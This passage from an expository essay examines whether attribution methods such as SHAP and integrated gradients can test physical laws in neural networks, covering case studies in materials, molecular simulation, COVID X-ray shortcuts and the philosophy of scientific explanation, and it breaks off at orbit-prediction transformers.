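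An input that a function ignores is different from one that is redundant in the data. If two inputs are always equal and the model averages them, neither adds any information to the other, but the function depends on both. Suppose that in a set of laboratory pendulums the longer ones always have heavier bobs. A model can then use the mass in place of the length and predict every recorded period correctly. Computing its Shapley values may reveal this by testing the model on a heavy bob with a short string, a combination that never occurs in the data. Such unrealistic combinations were a drawback in the last section, but they help here because the law also covers a heavy bob on a short string, so the model's error there violates the law.

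A correct model can appear to break a law when the baseline lies outside the law's domain. A pendulum's period is nearly independent of how far it swings, but only for small swings. If the period is 2 seconds for small swings, it is about 7 per cent longer for a swing of 60 degrees to each side. Explaining a correct prediction for a 5-degree swing with a 60-degree baseline therefore gives the swing a contribution of about −0.15 seconds, where an analyst applying the law would wrongly expect zero.

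Shapley values that condition on the known inputs can give credit to an input that the model ignores, as the two thermometers showed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that this method is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions. Shapley values with a fixed baseline, or integrated gradients, are safer for this purpose.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which features that are irrelevant to one prediction have non-zero Shapley values. These examples don't affect the argument about laws, because the function can still depend on a feature that makes no difference to one prediction. For example, a model might predict that a beam breaks under a heavy load at any temperature, and under a light load only when it is cold. Temperature makes no difference to the prediction for a heavily loaded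 beam on a cold day. It still gets half the credit if the baseline is a light load on a warm day, because the method also evaluates the model under the light load, where temperature does make a difference. The credit correctly shows that the function depends on temperature.

A trained network rarely ignores an input perfectly, so in practice the test is whether the input's contribution is small enough to disregard. Grosche (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, trained networks to predict the motion of a Duffing oscillator, a damped and driven system with a spring whose force isn't proportional to its stretch. When he added an irrelevant input to the training data, SHAP identified it reliably. LIME did so less well, and its results depended heavily on its settings. Anyone who wants to refute a law this way has to choose and justify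 a tolerance in physical units, such as a thousandth of a second for the pendulum.

### Why zero cannot confirm

The crop model could depend on temperature and still give it a contribution of zero, so a zero can't confirm a law that requires independence. Suppose the law requires the output to be independent of $x_2$, and the model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2(x_2 - 2).$$

With a baseline of zero and $x_2 = 2$, the second term is zero at both ends, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute zero to $x_2$. Between those points, the term falls to −1 and rises back to zero, and the two changes cancel. The gradient at $x_2 = 2$ is 2, so it would have revealed the dependence there. At $x_2 = 1$, the gradient is zero, but integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute −1 to $x_2$.

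Raskutti and colleagues point out that this kind of cancellation can occur with Shapley values as well as integrated gradients, but they don't claim it is common and know of no work that establishes how often it happens. Researchers do make the mistaken inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

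Averaging absolute contributions over many inputs makes cancellation much less likely to hide a dependence. This tests only the sampled inputs, so a dependence can still exist elsewhere. For a smooth function, integrated gradients or Shapley values that are zero at every input would rule out a dependence, but checking every input would take infinitely many attributions.

### Attributing the residual

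An analyst who has already found a violation can also use attribution methods to divide the residual among the inputs, since the residual is a single number.

Suppose a model of the two pipes computes $1.1x_1 + x_2$. With inflows of 20 and 30 kg per second, it predicts 52, so the residual is 2. With a baseline of zero flow, attributing the output gives contributions of 22 and 30, which makes the second pipe look more important. Attributing the residual gives 2 and 0, so the error comes from how the model handles the first pipe. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the attribution of the residual equals the attribution of the output minus that of the required total.

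The method can also show when a model satisfies a law at a particular input only because its errors cancel. For a model that computes $1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, the residual is zero when both inflows are 30, but the two pipes contribute +3 and −3 to it.

The baseline residual has to appear alongside the contributions. For the model that adds 5 kg regardless of the inflow, the residual is 5 and both contributions are zero, which means the violation is a constant offset that doesn't depend on any input. Inequalities need more care because the residual for a negative mass is zero wherever the model complies, so its gradient there is usually zero too and doesn't show how close the model is to a violation.

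Even a clear attribution identifies only the inputs that change the residual, not the faulty weights or training data responsible. *Shapley Based Residual Decomposition for Instance Analysis* (2023) divides residuals among data records instead of inputs, although "residual" there means prediction error, as is usual in statistics. Dividing a constraint's residual in a similar way could help developers find the records behind a violation.

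### A study of stress in materials

Some researchers expect more from attributions. *Explainable AI* (2026), a perspective article, argues that SHAP and integrated gradients, combined with causal tools, enable "a mechanistic understanding of deep-learning models". It also concedes that a model offers limited scientific insight if it is explainable in a narrow domain but fails outside it. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mechanics* (2021) had already proposed what it calls a physics-informing approach, which explains networks after they have learned from mechanical data.

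Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, make the stronger claim that their explanations can verify that their networks are "not merely curve-fitting" and have learned the underlying mechanisms. They trained the networks on synthetic data from known equations for three kinds of material: a rubber-like solid, a metal that deforms permanently, and a viscoelastic solid whose stress relaxes over time. The strength of their evidence differs a good deal between the rubber and the metal.

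For the rubber, the network takes one input, the stretch $\lambda$ (the length divided by the original length), and predicts the stress $\sigma$. The data come from the Mooney–Rivlin law, which the paper prints as

$$\sigma = 2\left(C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\lambda}\right)\left(\lambda - \lambda^{-2}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants of the material. The slope of this curve, the tangent modulus, measures how stiff the material is at a given stretch. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah report a correlation of 0.97 between the network's attributions and this analytic slope.

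The law fixes the slope at every stretch, so comparing the network's gradient with that slope tests whether the network obeys the law at the sampled stretches. This can catch errors that comparing stresses would miss, because a curve can wiggle closely around the correct one and have the wrong slope almost everywhere. But a network that made the rubber twice as stiff at every stretch would still have a correlation of 1 with the correct slope. The largest difference between the two slopes, in units of stress, would be a more useful measure.

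Integrated gradients add nothing here. With a single input, completeness means that the contribution equals the predicted stress minus the predicted stress at the baseline. The baseline is the unstretched material, where the stress is zero, so for an accurate network the attribution curve is the stress curve. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah take this match as confirmation of physical consistency, but a network that had learned a completely wrong curve would pass the same check.

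The direction of the trend is also puzzling. They describe a sensitivity that rises steadily with stretch and call this consistent with the tangent modulus. But the modulus of the law as printed falls with stretch, for example from 6 at $\lambda = 1$ to about 1.9 at $\lambda = 1.6$ when $C_1 = C_2 = 0.5$. The printed formula may lack a factor of $\lambda$, since it gives force per unit of original area while the text refers to Cauchy stress, which is force per unit of current area. With that factor, the modulus at $\lambda = 1.6$ is about 5.1, and whether it rises or falls overall depends on the constants. Printing the two slopes side by side at a few stretches would have cleared this up.

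Pati and Mallikarjunaiah also fitted the Mooney–Rivlin formula to the network's predictions and recovered the constants $C_1 = 0.329$ and $C_2 = 0.0923$. They interpret this as the network rediscovering the law. (The fitted $C_2$ lies outside 0.2 to 1.0, the range from which they say they drew both constants.) However, any accurate interpolation of the same data, even a table of stresses with straight lines between the entries, would yield about the same constants. Recovering them is useful evidence that the curve is right, but it doesn't show whether the network learned a mechanism or only fitted the curve.

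The evidence for the metal is a ranking. SHAP gave 68 per cent of the importance to plastic strain, the part of the deformation that remains after unloading, and 32 per cent to the total strain. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah conclude that the network gives priority to the material's memory of past loading, as the physics requires. But the law for the stress at any moment is

$$\sigma = E(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^p),$$

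where $E$ is the elastic stiffness, $\varepsilon$ the total strain and $\varepsilon^p$ the plastic strain. It gives the two strains equal weight with opposite signs, so it doesn't imply that either should dominate.

Whether the total strain or the plastic strain ranks first depends on the loading, even though the same law holds throughout. For a steel with $E$ = 200,000 megapascals (MPa) and a baseline of zero strain, a total strain of 0.010 and a plastic strain of 0.008 contribute +2,000 and −1,600 MPa, so the total strain ranks first. If the load is then reversed until the steel is under 200 MPa of compression, the total strain falls to 0.007 while the plastic strain stays at 0.008. The contributions become +1,400 and −1,600 MPa, and the plastic strain ranks first.

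The ranking would also miss a gross violation of the law. The false law $\sigma = E(\varepsilon + \varepsilon^p)$ has contributions of the same size, so a chart of absolute values would look identical, although the false law predicts 3,600 MPa instead of 400 MPa in the first state. The ranking also doesn't show that the network built up its own memory. The charts list the plastic strain among the inputs, so the network was given this part of the loading history.

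Rankings are also unstable. *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (Li, Wang and Barnard, 2024) presents three case studies from materials science and chemistry. Equally accurate models of the same task gave different explanations, as did different methods applied to one model. Some of these explanations conflicted with domain knowledge. Li and colleagues want scientists to stay in control of the interpretation and to balance explanations against their expertise. That is sensible for choosing what to investigate, but if someone picks an explanation because it fits the textbook law, the fit is no longer evidence that the model obeys that law.

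For the viscoelastic material, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah found spectral slopes of −11.93, −12.09 and −11.89 in the network's three layers, which they describe as fast, moderate and slow loss of memory. But they also state that a more negative slope means faster loss, which would make the middle layer the fastest, and the three values differ by less than 2 per cent. It is hard to see a physical hierarchy in these numbers without expecting one. "Verify" is too strong a word for any of this evidence. *LAWFUL* proposed a framework in 2026 for measuring how faithfully a network embodies a law over continuous variables, and reported that no existing framework did this.

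### A study of interactions between atoms

A study of molecules makes a better case for explanations, because it compares them with how the models perform in use. Chemists simulate a molecule's motion by calculating the force on each atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating this millions of times. Quantum calculations of the forces are slow, so many researchers now use neural networks instead. A small test error doesn't guarantee a usable simulation, because a network can predict the forces well for typical shapes of the molecule but so badly for an unusual one that the simulated molecule breaks apart.

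Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, examined two such networks, SchNet and PaiNN. In both, each atom exchanges messages with the atoms within a cutoff distance, over several layers. Ordinary attribution would credit single atoms, which shows little about how they interact. Esders and colleagues instead used a form of relevance propagation that credits walks, meaning the sequences of atoms along which messages travel. They turned the credits into shares that add up to one, and defined the interaction strength of two atoms as the total share of all walks that include both. They then compared these strengths with four chemical principles:

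- The strength depends on the types of atom and on the property that the network predicts.
- Properties of the molecule as a whole, such as the energy of its highest occupied orbital, need longer-range interactions than properties that are roughly sums over its parts, such as its total energy.
- The strength falls with distance according to a power law.
- The strength for two atoms at a given distance also depends on the atoms around them.

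These principles are qualitative expectations with no residual to compute, and some are easy to meet. For instance, SchNet and PaiNN both satisfied the principle about atom types, yet for energy predictions, bonds between two nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues can't say which is more accurate because no reference values exist.

The principle about range makes a more specific prediction, which held. Range here means the size of the largest walk with a share of at least 0.001. For total energy, it was 4.1 ångströms in SchNet and 3.9 in PaiNN (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the length of a chemical bond). For the orbital energy, it was 7.0 ångströms in both models.

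To connect the explanations with performance, Esders and colleagues trained five versions of PaiNN, with one to five layers, on a small peptide of 42 atoms. They adjusted the cutoff so that the number of layers times the cutoff was always 15 ångströms, and deliberately made some of these settings unreasonable. All five networks had test errors well below the usual standard for chemical accuracy. They then used each network to run 30 simulations of two million steps at 500 kelvin, three from each of ten starting shapes. They counted a run as unstable if the potential energy left the range from −200 to 200 kilocalories per mole, which typically meant that an atom had broken away.

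| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Interaction range (Å) | Spread at equal distance (powers of ten) | Unstable runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 8.55 | 0.70 | 22 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 5.57 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 4.03 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.57 | 1.70 | 11 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error, but the one-layer network failed in 22 runs and the two-layer network in none. The explanations help make sense of this. In the one-layer network, the interaction strength stopped falling after about 5 ångströms, so distant atoms influenced each other far too much. In the five-layer network, interactions between pairs of atoms at the same distance could differ in strength by a factor of more than 10,000. Esders and colleagues suspect that this is unphysical and helps to explain the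 unstable runs, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the failures.

Test error was also somewhat informative, since the networks with larger force errors failed more often, apart from the one-layer network. Five networks are too few to determine how far an explanation can depart from the principles before a simulation becomes unsafe, and Esders and colleagues set no such threshold in advance.

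A further comparison of two networks is more convincing. Both had three layers and a cutoff of 15 ångströms, longer than the molecule, so every atom could exchange messages with every other. One used a cosine function to weaken messages gradually as the distance approached the cutoff, and the other did not. Their force errors were almost equal, at 0.163 with the function and 0.159 without it, but the explanation revealed a serious fault in the second network that the test error did not. With the cosine function, the interaction strength kept falling with distance, and 1 run out of 30 was unstable. Without it, the strength fell at first and then rose again for distant atoms, and 24 runs were unstable.

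None of the five networks learned the power law, not even the two that never failed. Esders and colleagues explain that the networks' interaction strengths fell exponentially because the number of walks between two atoms falls roughly exponentially with distance when the cutoff is shorter than the molecule. The architecture thus builds in an exponential decay before training starts. The measure also matters, because it adds up shares of credit over walks, while the physical power laws concern energies and forces. A share of credit has no units of energy, and Esders and colleagues note that the interaction strength of two atoms inside a molecule has no exact chemical definition.

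They considered a more direct approach, moving an atom slightly and recording the effect on another. They decided against it because moving one atom changes its distance to all the others and may produce shapes unlike any in the training data. These are real difficulties, but the direct approach would at least measure energies.

Esders and colleagues conclude that models which deviate too far from fundamental physical and chemical principles produce unstable simulations, and that their results confirm such networks can learn these principles. The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. A strange pattern of interactions was a useful warning, but the networks that gave stable simulations still departed from the power law, and the four-layer network failed four times despite looking unremarkable. *Discovering learned interactions in proteins*, a note on later work that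 applies explanations to neural networks for protein simulation, also emphasises practical uses: designing better networks, debugging them and understanding when they might fail.

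## Whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation reveal how nature works

Scientists often want an explanation to tell them about the world as well as about the model. When a network predicts which patients have a disease, they hope that explaining the network will show how the disease works. Oh and Jin reject the natural-seeming inference that an explanation matches nature if it matches the model and the model matches nature. They argue that this wouldn't follow even if both matches were perfect.

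### What the two checks compare

Write $f$ for the real relation between inputs and outcomes, $h$ for the trained model and $g$ for the explanation. An explanation method $E$ produces the explanation from the model, so $g = E(h)$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Reliability compares the predictions of $h$ with the outcomes that $f$ produces.
2. Faithfulness compares $g$ with $h$.
3. A claim about the structure of a phenomenon concerns how its outcomes come about, meaning its causes, its mechanism, or what would have happened under other conditions.
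4. Neither comparison takes that structure as an input. A model that shares it and a model that doesn't can therefore pass both checks equally well.
5. Passing both checks therefore doesn't justify a claim about the structure.

A more detailed explanation doesn't supply the missing premise, because even a complete wiring diagram of a network describes only the network. Oh and Jin say that the premise has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory, similar systems whose structure we already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

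Researchers sometimes check an explanation's faithfulness by asking whether a heat map highlights what an expert would, which seems to test the explanation against nature. But this check works only if the model already relies on the right things. If a map misses a tumour, either the method has misdescribed the model or the model ignores the tumour, and we can't tell which from the map.

### A shortcut that new hospitals exposed

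Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several papers presented networks that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks had learned a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of disease. In many of these studies, all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a network could score well just by recognising the collection.

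Researchers at the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science department, trained networks on data assembled in the same way (Allen School, 2021). The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their performance fell by about half on images used to represent new hospitals. Networks trained on a second dataset, which came from a single region and seemed less vulnerable to this problem, had a similar drop.

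Heat maps for some of the networks highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the patient is which. A bright patch on its own is weak evidence that a network uses that region, as the watermark experiments showed, so DeGrave and his co-authors tested the marker directly. According to Oh and Jin, swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

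The explanations were therefore accurate about the marker and useful. But a map shows a marker and a cloudy patch of lung in the same colours. The researchers could call the marker spurious and the patch genuine because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

This case doesn't yet refute the idea that a reliable model and a faithful explanation reveal how nature works, because a model that fails at new hospitals isn't reliable. Someone could reply that the developers should have tested it more widely.

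### A proxy that no available data can expose

Wider testing removes only the shortcuts that fail in some of the data tested. The type of X-ray view partly determines how a patient sits or lies, but DeGrave and his co-authors found that the remaining differences in position had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of their datasets, so testing on both would not remove this shortcut. Oh and Jin ask us to suppose that the relationship holds in every population that anyone can test.

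If a model that uses signs of disease and a model that uses patient positioning make the same predictions on all the available data, their validation records are identical. Adding data from another hospital distinguishes them only if positioning there is not linked to disease in the same way. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which model relies on positioning, but by assumption the data include no such patient. Researchers have to edit signs of disease into an image or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both require knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice, which neither the validation record nor the explanation contains.

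Chest drains are close to a real example. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes networks that use it to recognise the condition. Any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way will have the same link, so a test at a new hospital could easily miss the problem. But the drain is no help in diagnosing untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. When the study's designers removed the images with drains from two public collections, performance fell. They could run this test because they knew what a drain is for.

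Oh and Jin define their proxy as one that no patient whose data could be collected would reveal. Their case therefore shows that testing can't rule out such proxies, but not how common they are. They are probably a smaller problem in a laboratory, where an experimenter can often break a correlation on purpose, than in climate science, where nobody can rerun the last century with different ocean conditions.

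### Two perfect predictors

The last case involves no shortcut. Suppose two programs predict how far a stone has fallen after a whole number of seconds, ignoring air resistance. Program A tracks the stone's speed and adds 4.9 metres for the first second, 14.7 for the second and 24.5 for the third, each step 9.8 metres longer than the one before. Program B squares the number of seconds and multiplies by 4.9. Both give 44.1 metres after three seconds, and they agree for every whole number of seconds.

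A faithful account of program A describes a speed that builds up, roughly as a falling stone's does, while a faithful account of program B describes a squaring operation that matches no process in the stone. Shapley values depend only on the outputs, so they can't distinguish the programs. An account of the internal steps can, but we can't learn from it which program's steps resemble the stone's motion.

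Oh and Jin use pairs like this to argue that a scientist with a perfect predictor and an accurate explanation of it may still not know how nature works. A scientist who takes the explanation as a description of nature ends up with a true belief if given program A and a false one if given program B. Even the true belief isn't knowledge, because it is true only by the luck of having been given the right program.

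### How much the argument proves

The argument is convincing about mechanisms, but it proves less about what would have happened under other conditions, which Oh and Jin also count as structure. Both programs correctly predict how far the stone would have fallen in five seconds. If $f$ describes what happens when someone changes the inputs, a model that agrees with it everywhere correctly predicts the result of every such change, whatever its internals. If $f$ only describes which inputs and outcomes occur together, the model can still be wrong about the effects of changing the inputs. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. This difference is important for the many physical laws that state how outcomes change with conditions.

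The step about luck also seems too strict. Scientific evidence rarely excludes every alternative, and it can still make a hypothesis more probable. Suppose nature is as likely as not to work through some feature X. Suppose also that, among networks that predict well, 60 per cent use X if nature does and 20 per cent use it if nature doesn't. Finding X in one such network raises the probability that nature uses it to

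$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that a version of this reasoning applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They suggest that the best explanation of these systems' success may be that they accurately represent critical aspects of what they model.

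The X-ray networks show the weak point, since coincidences shared by the training and test images explained their success on held-out images. Earlier results also give little reason to assume a large difference. Krell and colleagues thought their networks had learned different patterns from correlated inputs while predicting equally well, and the Lorenz-63 network's response to small changes could be least like the true system's where its forecasts were best.

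Neither reliability nor faithfulness provides the figures of 60 and 20 per cent, so Oh and Jin are right that the two checks need outside help. But that help can be modest. Someone with no theory of the particular phenomenon under study could train many networks on simulations whose workings are known and count how often the networks pick up the right feature.

### Trusting an output without looking inside

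Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, doubts that scientists need to see inside a model to believe its outputs. Under what he calls computational reliabilism, we have good grounds for believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, one that produces true outputs most of the time. We trust a microscope for similar reasons: its makers relied on the laws of optics, its users are competent, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users see.

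Durán doesn't think accuracy alone is enough to justify trusting an algorithm. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. As a check, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The original network looked reliable by ordinary technical standards, but Durán holds that its outputs don't give anyone grounds for believing that a person is a criminal. He thinks trust also depends on expert judgement, domain knowledge and the practices of a research community.

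Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions. A forecaster can reasonably believe a forecast without knowing why the model gets it right. They reject it for claims about mechanism, which Durán's definition doesn't cover. Their real disagreement with Durán is over what "reliability" includes. If it includes established theory and expert knowledge, it takes some of the phenomenon's structure as an input, and Oh and Jin's first premise no longer describes it. But the outside premise is still needed, now as part of the definition of reliability.

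### What could happen and what does happen

A how-actually explanation identifies what actually causes a phenomenon, while a how-possibly explanation describes something that could cause it. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a familiar example of the second kind. Counters of two colours sit on a checkerboard, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. The board ends up segregated even when the rule requires only a modest share of similar neighbours. The model shows one way a city could become segregated, but determining whether a real city, such as Chicago, became segregated this way requires evidence from that city.

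In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that an opaque network can also help us understand the world. On her account, the obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a shortage of good evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She gives the example of Schelling's model, which is just as informative however a programmer implements it. In later work, she adds that a model needn't resemble its target, as long as we can translate facts about the model into claims about the world.

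Oh and Jin agree that explanations of networks can supply how-possibly explanations, but only with outside support. The explanation has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems we already understand, or lead to a test. Program B shows why this support is needed, because squaring the time is a possible way to calculate the distance but not a possible account of what the stone does.

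In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) write that even a model with plenty of evidence behind it may not explain how nature works. AlphaFold2 has a strong link to the evidence because it learned from roughly 170,000 known protein structures. It predicts the final shape of a protein, but not how the chain folds into that shape. Boge and Mosig cite the philosophers Räz and Beisbart, who think such a model can improve our grasp of proteins as a subject but can't by itself explain why a protein folds as it does.

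Boge and Mosig are still optimistic about explanation methods, provided scientists treat the results as hypotheses and test them. A good test is an observation that one hypothesis predicts and its rival rules out, when both fit everything known so far. For example, lemons cured sailors of scurvy, which fitted the idea that any citrus juice would work. Boiled juice and West Indian limes then failed, which counted against citrus juice in general and in favour of a particular substance in fresh lemons, later identified as vitamin C. The sick patient in a healthy patient's position would be such a test for the X-ray models. The test should also use data other than those used to train and test the model, because a peculiarity of those data can distort both the explanation and the predictions.

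Oh (2024) earlier argued, in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, that post-hoc explanations can produce scientific knowledge. The defence rests on two ideas. The first is "mediated understanding", in which knowledge emerges from a back-and-forth between the model, the explanation, experts' existing knowledge and new measurements. The second is "bounded factivity", which allows an explanation to simplify as long as its users acknowledge where it departs from the truth, as physicists do when they ignore friction.

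Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on stained sections of human pancreas. Their best model focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, although most accounts of the disease centre on the insulin-producing beta cells. The explanations led them to examine the fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain these hormone-producing cells. They measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

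Oh presents this as a contribution to understanding the disease, and it may well be one, but the explanation only suggested what to measure. The support for the claim about diabetes comes from the measured distances, and it remains a hypothesis that the fat cells harm the islets. On this reading, the earlier defence is compatible with the later criticism, since both require empirical validation. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on a single case study and gives no measurable criterion for how much simplification is acceptable.

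### Agreement among explanation methods

Usually nobody has the correct explanation of a network to compare others with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose looking for consistency instead. They start with each method on its own. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two pairs of inputs and outputs, and $X(z)$ is the explanation of $z$, a robust method should satisfy

$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta,$$
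$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > \delta'.$$

Here $d'$ measures the distance between cases, $d$ measures the distance between explanations, and the user chooses the thresholds. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. Methods that meet this standard should also agree with one another about the same case, but they shouldn't agree indiscriminately across different cases.

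Popular explanation methods often fail. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which several kinds of heat map looked strikingly similar whether a network was trained or had random weights. They also cite work in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements. In the survey's online part, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either resolved the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

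Requiring different explanations for different cases suits physics poorly. At the junction where two pipes meet, the correct model adds the two inflows, so its gradient is (1, 1) whether the flows are small or large. The same explanation is right in both cases because the same law governs them. Schuster and Boge allow for exceptions and offer a weaker, probabilistic version of the requirement, but for a simple law every input can be an exception. Agreement between explanation methods is also less impressive when they share their mathematics, as gradient times input and basic relevance propagation do on ReLU networks.

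Consistency doesn't ensure correctness, as they accept. Even methods that met every criterion would only have given us a trustworthy description of the model. These methods would all have highlighted the laterality marker if applied to the X-ray networks.

### Building the structure in

A designer could instead supply the missing structure before training, by allowing only models whose parts correspond to parts of the phenomenon. O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend something like this for climate science. They want networks whose errors can be traced to a particular component, and one of their examples has layers that enforce conservation of energy. Climate modellers have long gained confidence in physics-based models by tracing errors this way, for instance to the treatment of clouds, whereas attribution only relates inputs to outputs. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*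 (2026) makes a related philosophical argument that ordinary networks do not easily qualify as representations of their targets, but that constraints from theory can make them representations in at least a modest sense.

Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the phenomenon correctly, but they answer that the designer put the structure in the model. The constraint is a claim about the world, so it is the same outside premise as before, introduced at an earlier stage.

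Forcing a model to obey a law also constrains only one level of detail. A designer can make the model of the three water tanks conserve total mass, but this doesn't determine how the model calculates the flow between tanks. It might use the difference in water levels, which drives the flow in the real pipes, or some unrelated pattern that gives the same numbers. The designer could specify that step as well, and then each step within it, but once every step was specified, the designer would have written the whole mechanism by hand, with nothing left for the model to learn.

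The structure does come from outside, but once someone has proposed it, a model's reliability can be evidence for or against it. Suppose that one of the tanks leaks 2 kg an hour. A model forced to conserve mass will predict a total that is 2 kg too high after an hour, and more training won't remove the error. These poor predictions are evidence against the constraint. Good predictions would be weaker evidence for it, because a wrong constraint can also fit the data.

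### When the law is already known

A known law solves part of the problem because it supplies the premise about nature from the start. For example, we already know that mass is conserved without using a neural network to discover it. But the law describes nature, so someone still has to compare the model with it.

Unless a model predicts nature perfectly, its accuracy cannot replace a direct comparison with the law. If $h$ equals $f$ throughout the law's domain and $f$ satisfies the constraint, then $h$ satisfies it too, though we still learn nothing about mechanism. Real models agree with nature only approximately and only where someone has checked, so the most we can infer from their accuracy is a limit on the residual at those inputs.

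A known law also makes it much easier to expose a proxy. The model that predicts a pendulum's period from its mass learned from pendulums whose longer strings always carried heavier bobs. For a heavy bob on a 0.25-metre string, it might predict a period of 2 seconds, when the law gives 1 second. The law reveals this error without anyone having to build or find such a pendulum. The X-ray networks can't be checked this way, because no formula gives the right diagnosis for an invented patient.

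Known physics can also help researchers find out what information a model uses. Boge and Mosig describe two experiments on networks that separate signals of interest from background in particle-physics data. In one, researchers added quantities calculated from physical laws to the inputs, and performance hardly improved. In the other, they statistically removed the information about such quantities, and performance collapsed. The results suggest that the networks had extracted this information from the raw data, but don't show how the networks calculated it or whether their outputs satisfied any particular law.

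An explanation chosen because it fits the law is no evidence that the model follows the law. The explanation method needs its own check, such as the marker swap in the X-ray study.

It is harder to settle whether a model uses the law internally, because the same law can be computed in more than one way. Program B evaluates the formula for the distance a stone falls, 4.9 times the square of the time. Program A never squares anything, but it contains a speed that grows at a constant rate. Either could count as having learned the law of falling bodies, depending on whether we mean the formula or the motion behind it. Researchers who ask whether a network trained on planetary orbits has learned gravity face the same choice, and have to say in advance what they would accept as a sign that it has.

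## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

Under Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Suppose a network predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly. "It has learned gravity" could then mean that someone can read the force off its activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing an input. It could mean that the network uses the force to work out the next position. Or it could mean that the law carries over to new tasks, so that after a few examples the network can predict something else that depends on gravity, such as the force itself. A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and much of the disagreement about orbit models comes from studies that apply different ones.

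### An early success with the laws of motion built in

Researchers had already extracted Newton's law from a neural network before the current debate. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on NASA data covering 30 years of motion, in half-hour steps, for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). One part of the network took the displacement between two bodies and returned a vector. For each body, the program added up the vectors from all the others and divided the sum by a trainable number to get the acceleration. It also made the vectors within each pair equal and opposite. These steps apply Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the vector represents a force and the trainable number represents a mass.

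Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the part that returned the vectors. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. When they put this formula into the program and refitted the masses, the average mass error fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The errors tended to be larger for bodies that barely pull on others, such as Mercury, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

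Lemos and colleagues stress that they could recover the law only because of what they had built into their network. It already included a force, and training determined the formula for that force. Their result leaves open whether a general-purpose network, trained only to predict positions, would learn the same law.

### A transformer trained on ten million planetary systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns gravity when trained to predict orbits. They simulated 10 million systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and left out the small gravitational pull between planets. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observed positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one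 unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and trained the 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next bin.

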